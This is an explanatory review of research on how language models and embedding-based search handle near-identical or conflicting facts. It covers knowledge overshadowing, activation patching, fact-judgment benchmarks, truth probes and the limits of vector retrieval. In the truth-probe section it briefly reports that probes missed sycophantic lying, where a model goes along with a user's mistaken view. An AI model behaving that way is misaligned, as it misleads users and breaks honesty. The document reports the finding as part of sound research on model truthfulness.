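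### When a common phrase displaces a rarer one

A model can also get a fact wrong when its training text stated it correctly more than once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, illustrate this with the phrases "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Both begin with "Happy", and the next word determines the ending. If "Happy New Year" is far more common in the training text, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent association displaces a rarer one that shares much of its wording.

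They asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", whose first author is Yi Tay. The model answered "Kaplan", the lead author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. The error resembles the trigram model's, except that the trigram model could not use the word that distinguished its two sentences. DeepSeek-V3 had the full title in its context, but the words that distinguished it from similar titles had too little effect on the answer.

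Zhang and colleagues measure overshadowing with a relative hallucination rate, R. They take how often the model gives the common ending to the rarer prompt, and divide it by how often the model correctly gives that ending to the common prompt. They then relate R to three variables:

- **P, relative popularity:** the number of training examples of the common association divided by the number of examples of the rarer one.
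- **L, relative length:** the number of tokens in the rarer prompt divided by the number of those tokens that distinguish it from the common one. If "Happy" and "Groundhog" are one token each, L is 2.
- **S, model size:** the number of parameters.

When one variable changes and the other two stay fixed, they find that

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The remaining symbols are constants that they estimate from the results. Because the relationship is logarithmic, increasing P from 5 to 10 adds as much to R as increasing it from 50 to 100. The formulas can hold only over a limited range, because they predict negative rates for small values and ever-higher rates for large ones.

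Zhang and colleagues got these results by training models from scratch on pairs of associations they made up from random tokens. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. They give the size of the training text as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, but either is tiny for models of this size.

They also further trained existing models on invented facts about things like times and places. The formulas from the first experiment predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. This is better evidence for the law than the original fit, because the formulas predicted results from a different kind of text.

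Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it is put in the box. When the question was short, the model correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they described the rest of the famous experiment at greater length, it answered 50%. In the longer question, the cat was still dead, but much more of the text matched the usual version, in which the cat starts out alive.

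The result for model size needs more caution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models lose rare distinctions because they compress their training text more effectively. But their experiment changed only the number of parameters, while developers often train larger models on more text as well, which may give a model enough examples of a rare fact to retain it. Larger models also did worse on the original *TruthfulQA*, but that pattern did not last.

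Overshadowing does not necessarily erase the rarer fact. Zhang and colleagues devised a method, CoDA, that hides parts of the prompt and compares the model's predictions with and without them to find words that have too little influence on the answer. In the Groundhog example, "Year" would still be likely after "Happy" alone, so CoDA would subtract the log probability of "Year" after "Happy" from its log probability after "Happy Groundhog". This favours endings that depend on the word "Groundhog".

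On its creators' own test of overshadowed associations, CoDA raised the share of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral 7B and from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama 2 7B, though about half of the answers were still wrong. CoDA involves no further training, so the models must already have stored something that pointed to the correct endings.

### Where stored claims compete inside the network

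In overshadowing, both associations are true and the model applies the wrong one. A model may also store two contradictory claims. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, models that stored conflicting biographies became less certain in their last few layers. The researchers used two techniques to find which parts of the network were responsible.

The first technique is the logit lens. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which adds to a running set of numbers. The model normally converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. It can show at which layer a competing university gains probability, but not which component caused the change.

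To test for causes, the researchers used activation patching. They gave the model a prompt, such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", about someone with two conflicting biographies. They then replaced one component's activations with those from another run, in which the model had named the university they wanted, and let the model recompute everything downstream. If the answer changed to that university, the component had influenced the choice.

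The replacement activations came either from a prompt about a different person who had only one biography, or from the comparison model, which had not been trained on the second biographies. The second method, called cross-model patching, kept the person and the prompt the same.

They also ran the experiment on *DynamicQA*, a collection of questions about real facts, and created conflicts by adding altered versions of its passages to the training text. The table shows how often two kinds of intervention made the model answer with the other claim. The first uses cross-model patching to replace the activations of the single most effective attention layer. The second amplifies attention heads, the smaller units within those layers that carry information between tokens. The researchers selected the 30 heads that contributed most to the desired answer and multiplied their signal by five.

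| Model | Best layer, invented people | Best layer, real facts | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

In all four models, the most effective layer was among the last few, which supports the logit lens results. Amplifying selected heads worked better than replacing a whole layer. But the researchers had to decide in advance which answer they wanted, and the same method could promote a false claim. The high success rates show that these components influence the choice, but don't establish that they distinguish true claims from false ones.

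The researchers also looked for a set of heads that handles every conflict. They patched only the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the 1,000 conflicts. Depending on the model, this changed 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts. The researchers suggest that separate groups of components retrieve the two claims, and that the model gives whichever answer receives the stronger signal. Their selection method was fairly crude, so a shared mechanism could still exist.

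Every intervention in the table was less effective on real facts. The researchers found fewer heads that supported only one of the competing answers, possibly because both answers had already appeared in many other contexts during pretraining. Even the conflicts about real facts came from passages that the researchers had altered and added in later training, so conflicts that arise naturally in pretraining may work differently. The interventions also covered only attention heads and layers, leaving out the network's other main component, the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to recalling facts.

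## Asked directly, can a model recognise which claim is true?

Judging a claim is a different task from producing one, so a model that wrongly gives 1899 as the Eiffel Tower's opening year may still answer "no" when asked whether the tower opened in 1899. Researchers test a model's judgment by showing it true statements and altered copies with no documents to consult, so it can rely only on its stored knowledge.

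Researchers make an altered copy by changing one part of a fact, such as a date, a number, a name or the relation between two names. For example, "Eiffel's company built the tower" might become "Eiffel's company bought the tower". The choice of replacement affects how hard the test is. As Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre point out in *The Future of Facts* (2026), a model can rule out a banana as France's capital far more easily than it can rule out London.

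Most of these tests show the model one statement at a time and ask whether it is true. A model that always answers "yes" gets every true statement right and every altered copy wrong, for an average of 50%. Readers need separate scores for the true statements and the altered copies to tell whether a model recognises the truth or just tends to agree.

### Altered facts in eight languages

In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and an object. For example, an entry might link Washington, D.C. to the United States through the property "capital of". They sampled 500 facts and made four false versions of each, replacing the subject in two and the object in the other two. In each pair, one replacement was random and the other was an item that Wikidata connects to the same property, which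 was usually more similar to the original. A random replacement could make Washington the capital of a chemical element, while a more similar one could make it the capital of Canada.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each version as a sentence in eight languages, which gave 20,000 statements. Five models then labelled every statement true, false or unsure, and Park and colleagues counted "unsure" as wrong. These are the shares that the models got right in English and Korean, where the false statements are those with a close replacement for the object:

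| Model | True, English | False, English | True, Korean | False, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 79.2% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 76.4% | 88.4% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 87.6% | 67.2% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.8% | 88.2% | 40.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0% | 72.2% | 21.6% | 79.4% |

Llama accepted about 70% of the false Korean statements, so it averaged 59% in Korean, not far above the 50% it would have scored by always answering "true". On true statements alone, Korean would have been its best language. Llama did 28 points worse in Korean than in German on the false statements, but only about 5 points worse on a standard multiple-choice exam.

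The Qwen models had the opposite bias and rejected many true statements. Qwen3 14B also answered "unsure" fairly often. When those answers are excluded, it accepted 27.4% of the true Korean statements and rejected 95.9% of the false ones.

Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean or Japanese, which may explain part of its drop. But Mistral Nemo's developer says its model supports both, and that model also did much worse on false statements in the two languages. Gemini's results were steadier, though it had an advantage because it wrote the sentences. Park and colleagues mainly wanted to test small models that people can run on their own computers, so the error rates may not apply to the largest current models.

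### Are closer falsehoods harder to reject?

In SWORD, models mostly found false claims easier to reject when they were closer to the true one. Park and colleagues compared close and random replacements of the subject or object across five models and eight languages, for a total of 80 comparisons. In 59 of them, the model did at least as well on the close replacements. This was true in all 16 comparisons for Gemini and in half of those for Mistral Nemo. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rejected 76.4% of the close object replacements in English but only 66.8% of the random ones.

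Park and colleagues suggest that nonsensical sentences are so unlike the models' training text that the models' verdicts become unstable. If so, the models are judging partly by how familiar a combination of names is. An imperfect measure of similarity could also explain part of the result. Labelling errors probably don't explain it. SWORD treats a statement as false if Wikidata lacks it, and Wikidata is incomplete, so some true statements may be labelled false. Those statements are more likely to be among the close replacements, which would make the close replacements look harder.

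Davidson and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. They asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song if it had held that position in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs from the week before or after, and had faded for songs five weeks away.

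The two results are compatible if the difficulty depends on how closely a false statement resembles something the training text presents as true. Washington has never been the capital of Canada, whereas last week's number three song did hold that position, and many pages will have reported it. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, SWORD's scores probably overstate how well models distinguish near-identical claims, such as an outdated figure and its replacement, because these are more like the chart positions.

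### Judging a fact and acknowledging a belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test built on 500 factual statements and 500 false, altered versions of them. Some questions are about whether a statement is true, and others are about someone's belief in it. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions.

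According to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) correctly judged an average of 84.8% of the true statements but only 71.5% of the false ones. GPT-4o and later models did about equally well on both, averaging 91.1% on true statements and 91.5% on false ones.

The models did worse on the belief questions. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is "yes" even if X is false, but the newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones.

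Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that the verb makes a large difference. They put the first-person task to 10 openly available models and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The table shows the gap for four of the 18, which is the models' average accuracy when the claim is true minus their accuracy when it is false:

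| Expression | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember that X | +50 |
| I am certain that X | +49 |
| I believe that X | +28 |
| I seriously doubt that X | −14 |

Nguyen and Salim attribute this to the models checking whether X is true when asked only whether the user believes it. This would also explain why the gap reverses for "seriously doubt". If a user doubts something true, a model that checks the fact may answer "no" because the doubt is misplaced, even though the user does doubt it.

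The researchers sorted a sample of the models' written reasoning by strategy. When the claim was false, responses that checked the fact were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This gap might reflect which questions prompt a check rather than the checking itself, so the researchers also changed the instructions. For four expressions of belief, including "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when the instructions forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37.2% when they required it.

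A low score on the belief questions is poor evidence that a model can't recognise a false claim. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 83% of the false claims when asked whether they were true, but confirmed that users held a false belief in only 59% of cases. When Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention the model paid to the claim while writing its answer, the second figure rose to 71%, and the model still rejected 80% of the false claims. The other nine models showed little or no clear benefit, and the study included none of the leading commercial models.

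### Producing an answer and judging it

A model's verdicts can disagree with its own answers. *RankAlign* (2025) describes a generator-validator gap in which a model may judge its own answer wrong, or accept one that it would not have given. The paper sets a stricter standard for consistency than agreement on the top answer. If a model ranks 1889 as a more likely answer than 1899, and 1899 as more likely than 1925, its confidence in confirming each year should follow the same order.

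Judging a claim should be easier than producing an answer, because the model only has to choose between two words instead of picking one or more tokens from its whole vocabulary.

To see how the gap develops, Davidson and colleagues trained eight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated each fact in ten ways but contained no questions. After each pass through this text, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

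All the models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. With more training, most closed this gap, but the smallest Phi-4 model never did. The training loss, the penalty that developers normally monitor, kept falling smoothly and did not show when the gap opened or closed. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models soon lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts but could still judge many of them correctly.

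Davidson and colleagues also updated facts by replacing the answer in every training sentence and continuing the training. The models then gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but accepted both the new and the old answer when they had to judge. The new text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates rarely do either. For example, a news report that names a new chief executive may not mention the previous one. Such a model may therefore confirm an outdated claim when asked about it, even though it would give the current answer to an open question.

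### How much does asking for a verdict help?

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts, using American share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They give the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013. Alice is right. For games from that period, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If its two verdicts are independent, asking it about each person's score has four possible outcomes:

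| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| It accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| It accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| It rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When the model accepts only one score, that score is correct about 97% of the time. But in more than a quarter of cases it accepts both or neither, so Alice and Bob still don't know which is right. The model's verdicts on the two scores may also not be independent. A model that knows nothing about a game could easily accept both.

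GPT 5.4's 50% for producing a score and its average of 84% for judging one are not directly comparable, because a guess gives the right verdict half the time but almost never produces the right score. A model that knew half the scores and guessed the rest would get 75% of its verdicts right. GPT 5.4 did 9 points better than that, so it does seem to have recognised some scores that it could not produce. It may have remembered which team won, or roughly by how much, without remembering the exact score.

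Davidson and colleagues correct for guessing in their own measure. If α is the probability that a user proposes a wrong answer, a model's score as a judge is

(1 − α) × P(accepts the right answer) + α × P(rejects the wrong answer)

They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, because a model could score that much by giving the same verdict every time. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so a useful judge has to be right more often than that.

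The size of the gap depended on how widely the web covers a subject. For share prices, which many pages report, the models could usually both produce and judge the recent figures. For lottery numbers, the gap did not fully close in any year. More reasoning did not significantly change how often the models produced or judged facts correctly, though it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept claims, whether true or false. Smaller versions of the models had wider gaps. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, mostly declined to produce answers about the less-covered subjects but still judged claims about them.

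A second model is a less reliable check than it seems. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each got more than 90% of the share prices right, but they were both wrong on the same price more than twice as often as chance would predict. The models that answer best are also not always the best judges. *UQ* (2025), a study of unsolved questions, found that OpenAI's o3 judged answers better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini produced better answers. Models' ability to judge answers to hard questions generally grew faster than their ability to produce them, although the trend was noisy. In one comparison, the study's automated judge accepted 12% of a model's answers, but human reviewers accepted only 4%.

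### Choosing between two claims side by side

Another way to test a model is to show it both claims and ask which is true. A tendency to say "yes" or "no" then no longer affects the score, but a preference for the first or second option does. Suppose a model knows the answer for 60% of the pairs and picks the first option for the rest. It scores 100% if the true claim always comes first, 80% if that claim comes first in half the pairs, and 60% if it always comes second.

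Researchers can detect such a preference by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting only the pairs that a model gets right both times. This model would score 60%, the share of pairs in which it recognises the true claim regardless of order.

Nguyen and Salim checked for order effects by moving the "yes" option to different positions in their belief questions. Accuracy did not collapse at any position for any of the 10 models. But these questions were about what the user believed and had three options, including "undeterminable". Order could matter more when a model chooses between two near-identical claims, especially if it has little relevant knowledge.

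### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers can look for a verdict in a model's internal activations instead of asking for one. They record the model's activations as it reads many true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to predict from the activations whether a statement is true. The important test is whether the probe also works on subjects it did not see in training.

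In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trace the idea of truth directions through several earlier papers. Burns and colleagues (2023) separated true from false statements using a classifier trained without labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a more complex classifier on labelled statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) later found that it failed on negated statements. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear probe was enough to separate true from false statements, and that it also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

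Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe for every layer of four small models. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers. They took the list h for the last token of a statement, which can carry information from the whole sentence, and subtracted the average list μ. The probe then calculates

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the 4,096 weights in w, which define the "truth direction". The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by its weight and adds up the results. A large positive total means the statement is probably true, and a large negative total means it is probably false.

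They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

For simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But when Poulis and colleagues tested the same probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. A probe would fail this way if it had learned to detect that Paris and France belong together, because it would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

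The probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well. The activations there contained a signal for truth that did not depend on whether the sentence had a "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had tested the suspicion that failures with negation had more to do with the model than with the probe, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found that probes carried over well to logical variations of a statement but less well to general question sets.

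Poulis and colleagues looked for the cause by making the statements harder without changing the subject. One statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on statements like this one scored 0.82. But a probe trained on lists of two cities, which a model can judge without really counting, scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three.

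The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction they found was almost unrelated to the one without the question. Some probes also worked better on kinds of statements they weren't trained on when the prompt asked for a judgement. With such a prompt, a probe trained on sums with two operations averaged 0.96 on statements about cities.

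In larger models, a probe can cover a wider range of subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. These probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken view. However, a probe trained on all the types of data together did well on every type.

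### What a truth probe can establish

If a probe works on new subjects, the model's activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, at least for statements like those in the test. That information may reflect how familiar a claim is rather than whether it is true. People often write true statements about well-known cities, for example, so a probe could score well by detecting familiarity. Popular misconceptions would be a better test because the familiar claim is false.

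A probe also can't recover facts that the model never learned, such as the date an obscure village hall opened. The city statements used by Poulis and colleagues don't test this, because they all draw on the same fairly common knowledge. A probe that scored above chance on unknown facts might be relying on clues in the wording, like the classifier that Namjoo and colleagues trained on the answers in *TruthfulQA*.

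A model may also fail to use the information a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' own answers, but they cite *Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 paper that documented three kinds of disagreement between probes and models' answers. When a model was unsure of its answer, the probe's confidence was often a better guide to whether a claim was true. Developers could use a probe to flag doubtful answers, but they would first have to test it on the kinds of claims and prompts their system handles.

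## Can a search system fetch the right one of two near-identical passages?

An assistant that looks up the Eiffel Tower's opening date does not have to rely on its stored knowledge, but it can only use the pages its search returns. Suppose a collection holds almost identical reports on drug trials from 2019, 2020 and 2021, and a user asks about the 2020 trial. All three reports may be true, but only the 2020 report answers the question. If one page says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and another says 1899, however, both match the question equally well and only one is true. Search systems rank pages mainly by how well they match the question, so a page that matches well may still be false.

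### Similarity as an angle

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, describe the dominant design for search by embedding. An embedding model turns every passage into one embedding, also called a vector, and the system stores these vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

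cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q · d means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings often have a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" has the vector (4, 3) and the page that says 1889 has (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. A page about another Paris landmark, at (0, 5), scores 0.60. If the page that says 1899 has the vector (3.1, 3.9), it scores 0.967 and ranks first. The search has found the right topic, but the order of the top two pages depends on a small difference between their vectors that has nothing to do with which year is true.

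Training gives the model little reason to move those two pages apart. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) sets out the standard training penalty:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

In this formula, s⁺ is the similarity between a question and a passage that answers it, each s⁻ is the similarity between the question and a wrong passage, and τ is a small constant. If τ is 0.05, the right passage scores 0.80, and the only wrong passage is about something else and scores 0.20, the penalty is about 0.000006, so the model learns almost nothing from the example. If the wrong passage is instead a near-copy that scores 0.79, the penalty is about 0.6. The model therefore learns to separate near-copies only if its training examples include them, but the wrong passages are often just the answers to other questions in the same batch.

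Developers can add "hard negatives", which are wrong passages that score highly, to the training data. They usually pick passages that look similar to the question but that nobody has marked as relevant. *CA-HNM* (2026) points out that an unmarked passage may still be relevant, and that the method doesn't check whether the passage is incompatible with the right one. A second page with the correct answer, 1889, could end up among the wrong examples.

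Knowing in advance which items are different helps in training a search system to separate them. The training set in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) pairs business and personal records with records of other firms and people that share a name, a building or a city. Such pairs can be made from a customer database, but nobody has labelled the web this way.

### What a "not" does to the vector

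Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used a model called SONAR to embed a long sentence from US federal regulations saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Changing it to "may not" gave 0.98, so the sentence with the opposite meaning was closer to the original than the harmless rewording.

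That example covers only one sentence and one embedding model, but the researchers also ran a larger test. A language model rewrote thousands of pairs of neighbouring sentences from the regulations, either keeping the meaning or clearly changing it. The researchers compared several ways of detecting the changes, each set to give a verdict on about half the examples. Embedding each pair as a single text and comparing cosines caught 75% of the changed pairs that received a verdict. The researchers' own method, which embeds each sentence separately and uses the step from one to the next, caught 98.6%. The embeddings evidently contained much of the information needed, but it may have been harder to detect with the first method because the change made up a smaller part of the text.

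Numbers can be fragile too. Ten times, Kersting and colleagues added a little random noise to the embedding of a sentence about costs and turned the result back into text. The wording hardly changed, and all ten versions kept the main estimate of $29 million. But none gave the correct range of $7.7 to $87 million. One had $77 to $87 million and another had $7,700 to $8,700. Some of these errors may come from the program that turns embeddings back into text rather than the noise.

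### A test with near-identical documents

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) tested search on near-identical documents. Its benchmark has 40 documents in 10 groups of four. Documents in a group share more than 90% of their words but give different values. In the printed example, the documents are about trials of the cancer drug erlotinib and differ in the year, the trial phase and the concentration at which the drug blocked its target. The average similarity within groups was 0.977.

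Embedding search ranked the right document first 20% of the time. Picking at random from the four documents in the right group would have given 25%. With one question per document, that would be 8 right answers out of 40 instead of 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The search seems to have found the right group but chosen among its documents no better than chance. The benchmark is tiny, though, and Zahn and Chana built it to show a weakness that their own storage system avoids.

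A search system has little basis for separating two documents with a similarity of 0.977. If two documents have vectors of length 1 and a similarity of c, their scores for any question can differ by at most √(2 − 2c), which is 0.21 here. The gap is that large only if the question's vector points along the difference between the document vectors, and its similarity to the right document would then be only about 0.11. The vector of a question on the same topic as both documents points in a very different direction, so the gap is usually much smaller.

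Ordinary embedding search did far better on Zahn and Chana's main collection of up to 10,000 invented drug facts, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017. The system fetched the five most similar facts and passed them to Claude Sonnet, which answered every question correctly at every collection size tested. Zahn and Chana explain that each fact contained enough unique words for the embeddings to separate it from the rest. Fetching five passages may also have helped, since the right one didn't have to come first. With groups of four documents, fetching five would often bring in the whole group, leaving the language model to tell them apart.

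### The cost of noticing details

Developers can train an embedding model to notice small details, but it may then get worse at other searches. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) calls this the granularity dilemma. The researchers collected 3,024 short image captions in Chinese and 404 search phrases, and labelled how relevant every caption was to every phrase. A search for "purple flower" could bring up purple butterflies. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 11 embedding models scored between 76 and 87 on nDCG@10, which is highest when the most relevant captions come first in the top ten results. People scored about 98 on a sample of the phrases. Larger models did not always score higher, and one with 0.1 billion parameters beat another in the same series with 1.5 billion.

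The researchers suspected the training data. The questions in large training sets mostly come from what people type into search engines, and these tend to be about the main topic of a page. So they further trained a small model called BGE on captions paired with summaries, with keywords, or with both. They also tested it on searches for products and videos:

| Added training | Captions | Products | Videos |
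|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 |
| Summaries | 84.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Keywords | 88.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Both | 91.8 | 60.2 | 65.2 |

Training on keywords made the model better at finding details in captions but lowered its scores on the other searches by 6 to 8 points. Training on summaries of the same captions lowered them by only about 2 points, so most of the loss came from the keywords rather than from the switch to captions. In one search, for the second season of the television series *Alone* in Chinese, the model trained on keywords gave too much weight to "season 2" and "Chinese" and too little to the name of the series.

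Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found a similar cost for changes of meaning. They start from an argument by Kang and colleagues about embeddings that group texts by content. If the vector for a phrase has to stay close to the vectors for each of its parts, the best choice is roughly their sum:

e(x₁x₂) ≈ (e(x₁) + e(x₂)) / ‖e(x₁) + e(x₂)‖

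A sum is the same in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same vector. Word order affects the vectors from real models to some extent, so the formula describes a tendency rather than their exact behavior.

Ralev and colleagues trained two versions of each of four embedding models. The first version learned from ordinary questions and answers. The second also learned from sentences with a negation added, roles swapped or a spatial relation reversed, which it had to treat as wrong matches. On general search tests, the second version's nDCG@10 was 8% to 9% lower for the three small models and 40% lower for the larger one (0.324 instead of 0.543).

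In return, the models gave lower similarity scores to sentences with a negation or a reversed spatial relation, though the gain for swapped roles was less clear. The 40% figure comes from one type of model, and because the researchers fixed the training time, the second version may have learned less from ordinary questions. But all four models got worse, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing.

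### How many sets of documents can a vector return?

A separate argument concerns the size of the vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n documents in which a user might want any set of k. They required a margin, meaning that every document in the wanted set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. For vectors of length 1 with d numbers each, they proved that returning every possible set requires

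d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof compares two sets of documents, with some document i only in the first and some document j only in the second. The system must score i at least 2γ above j for the first set's question, and j at least 2γ above i for the second's. Weller and colleagues show that the two question vectors must then be at least 2γ apart. At most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ vectors can all be that far from one another, so if there are more sets than that, the system cannot return them all.

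With a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula requires each embedding to have at least 12 numbers for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Weller and colleagues report that most embeddings for searching the whole web have fewer than 1,000 numbers, and that the largest used in research have about 4,096.

A test called LIMIT has 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who likes a particular thing, such as Hawaiian pizza, and exactly two descriptions are right. The right answers all come from the same 46 people, and the questions cover almost every possible pair of them. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right descriptions into their top 100 results. On a smaller version with only those 46 people's descriptions, no model could reliably get both right ones into the top 20.

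The theorem is about the number of different sets of documents that users might want, so it does not show that embeddings must confuse near-identical texts. Weller and colleagues say they can't predict which kinds of sets will fail. The limit is very weak when a user wants a single document. For one document out of a million, the formula requires only six numbers.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite an older result that vectors of 2k + 1 numbers are always enough to score any k wanted documents above the rest. Three numbers are therefore enough for one document, though the margin may be extremely small. The researchers also proved that vectors can reach nearly the best possible margin with a size that grows only with k times the logarithm of the number of documents.

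Vector size doesn't fully explain the poor results on LIMIT either. Weller and colleagues found that vectors of 12 numbers are enough for the version with 46 descriptions if they adjust the vectors directly instead of computing them from text. Wikum and colleagues looked for the cause in 20 sets of search tasks, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors and calculated a vector for each question that ranked the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all the tasks, searches using these vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. Searches using the vectors that embedding models computed from the questions rarely found more than 50%.

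The models seem to have trouble turning a new question into the right vector. After further training on LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B found all the right documents for the questions it had trained on but only 6.8% of them for new questions, even though all of those documents had appeared in training. Wikum and colleagues also built an artificial task where a small network could compute perfect question vectors, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn how. They offer this difficulty in learning as a possible explanation. Their experiments used only one training recipe, so a better one might narrow the gap.

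This suggests that, for near-identical passages, a suitable question vector may exist even when the system doesn't find it. But LIMIT's descriptions have different names and mostly different likes, so they aren't near-identical. Zahn and Chana's 40 documents are a more direct test, though a small one.

### Keyword search and one vector per token

Keyword search is the oldest alternative. The standard method, BM25, ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, and *Latent Terms* (2026) reports the same in an independent rerun. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the embedding model Qwen3's fell by 38.9%. Many search systems therefore combine keyword search with embeddings.

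Keyword search can separate near-identical passages if the question includes the word that distinguishes them, such as the year of a trial. The question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" contains no such word. If a user asks why the tower opened in 1899, BM25 will rank the page with the wrong year higher, because that page contains "1899".

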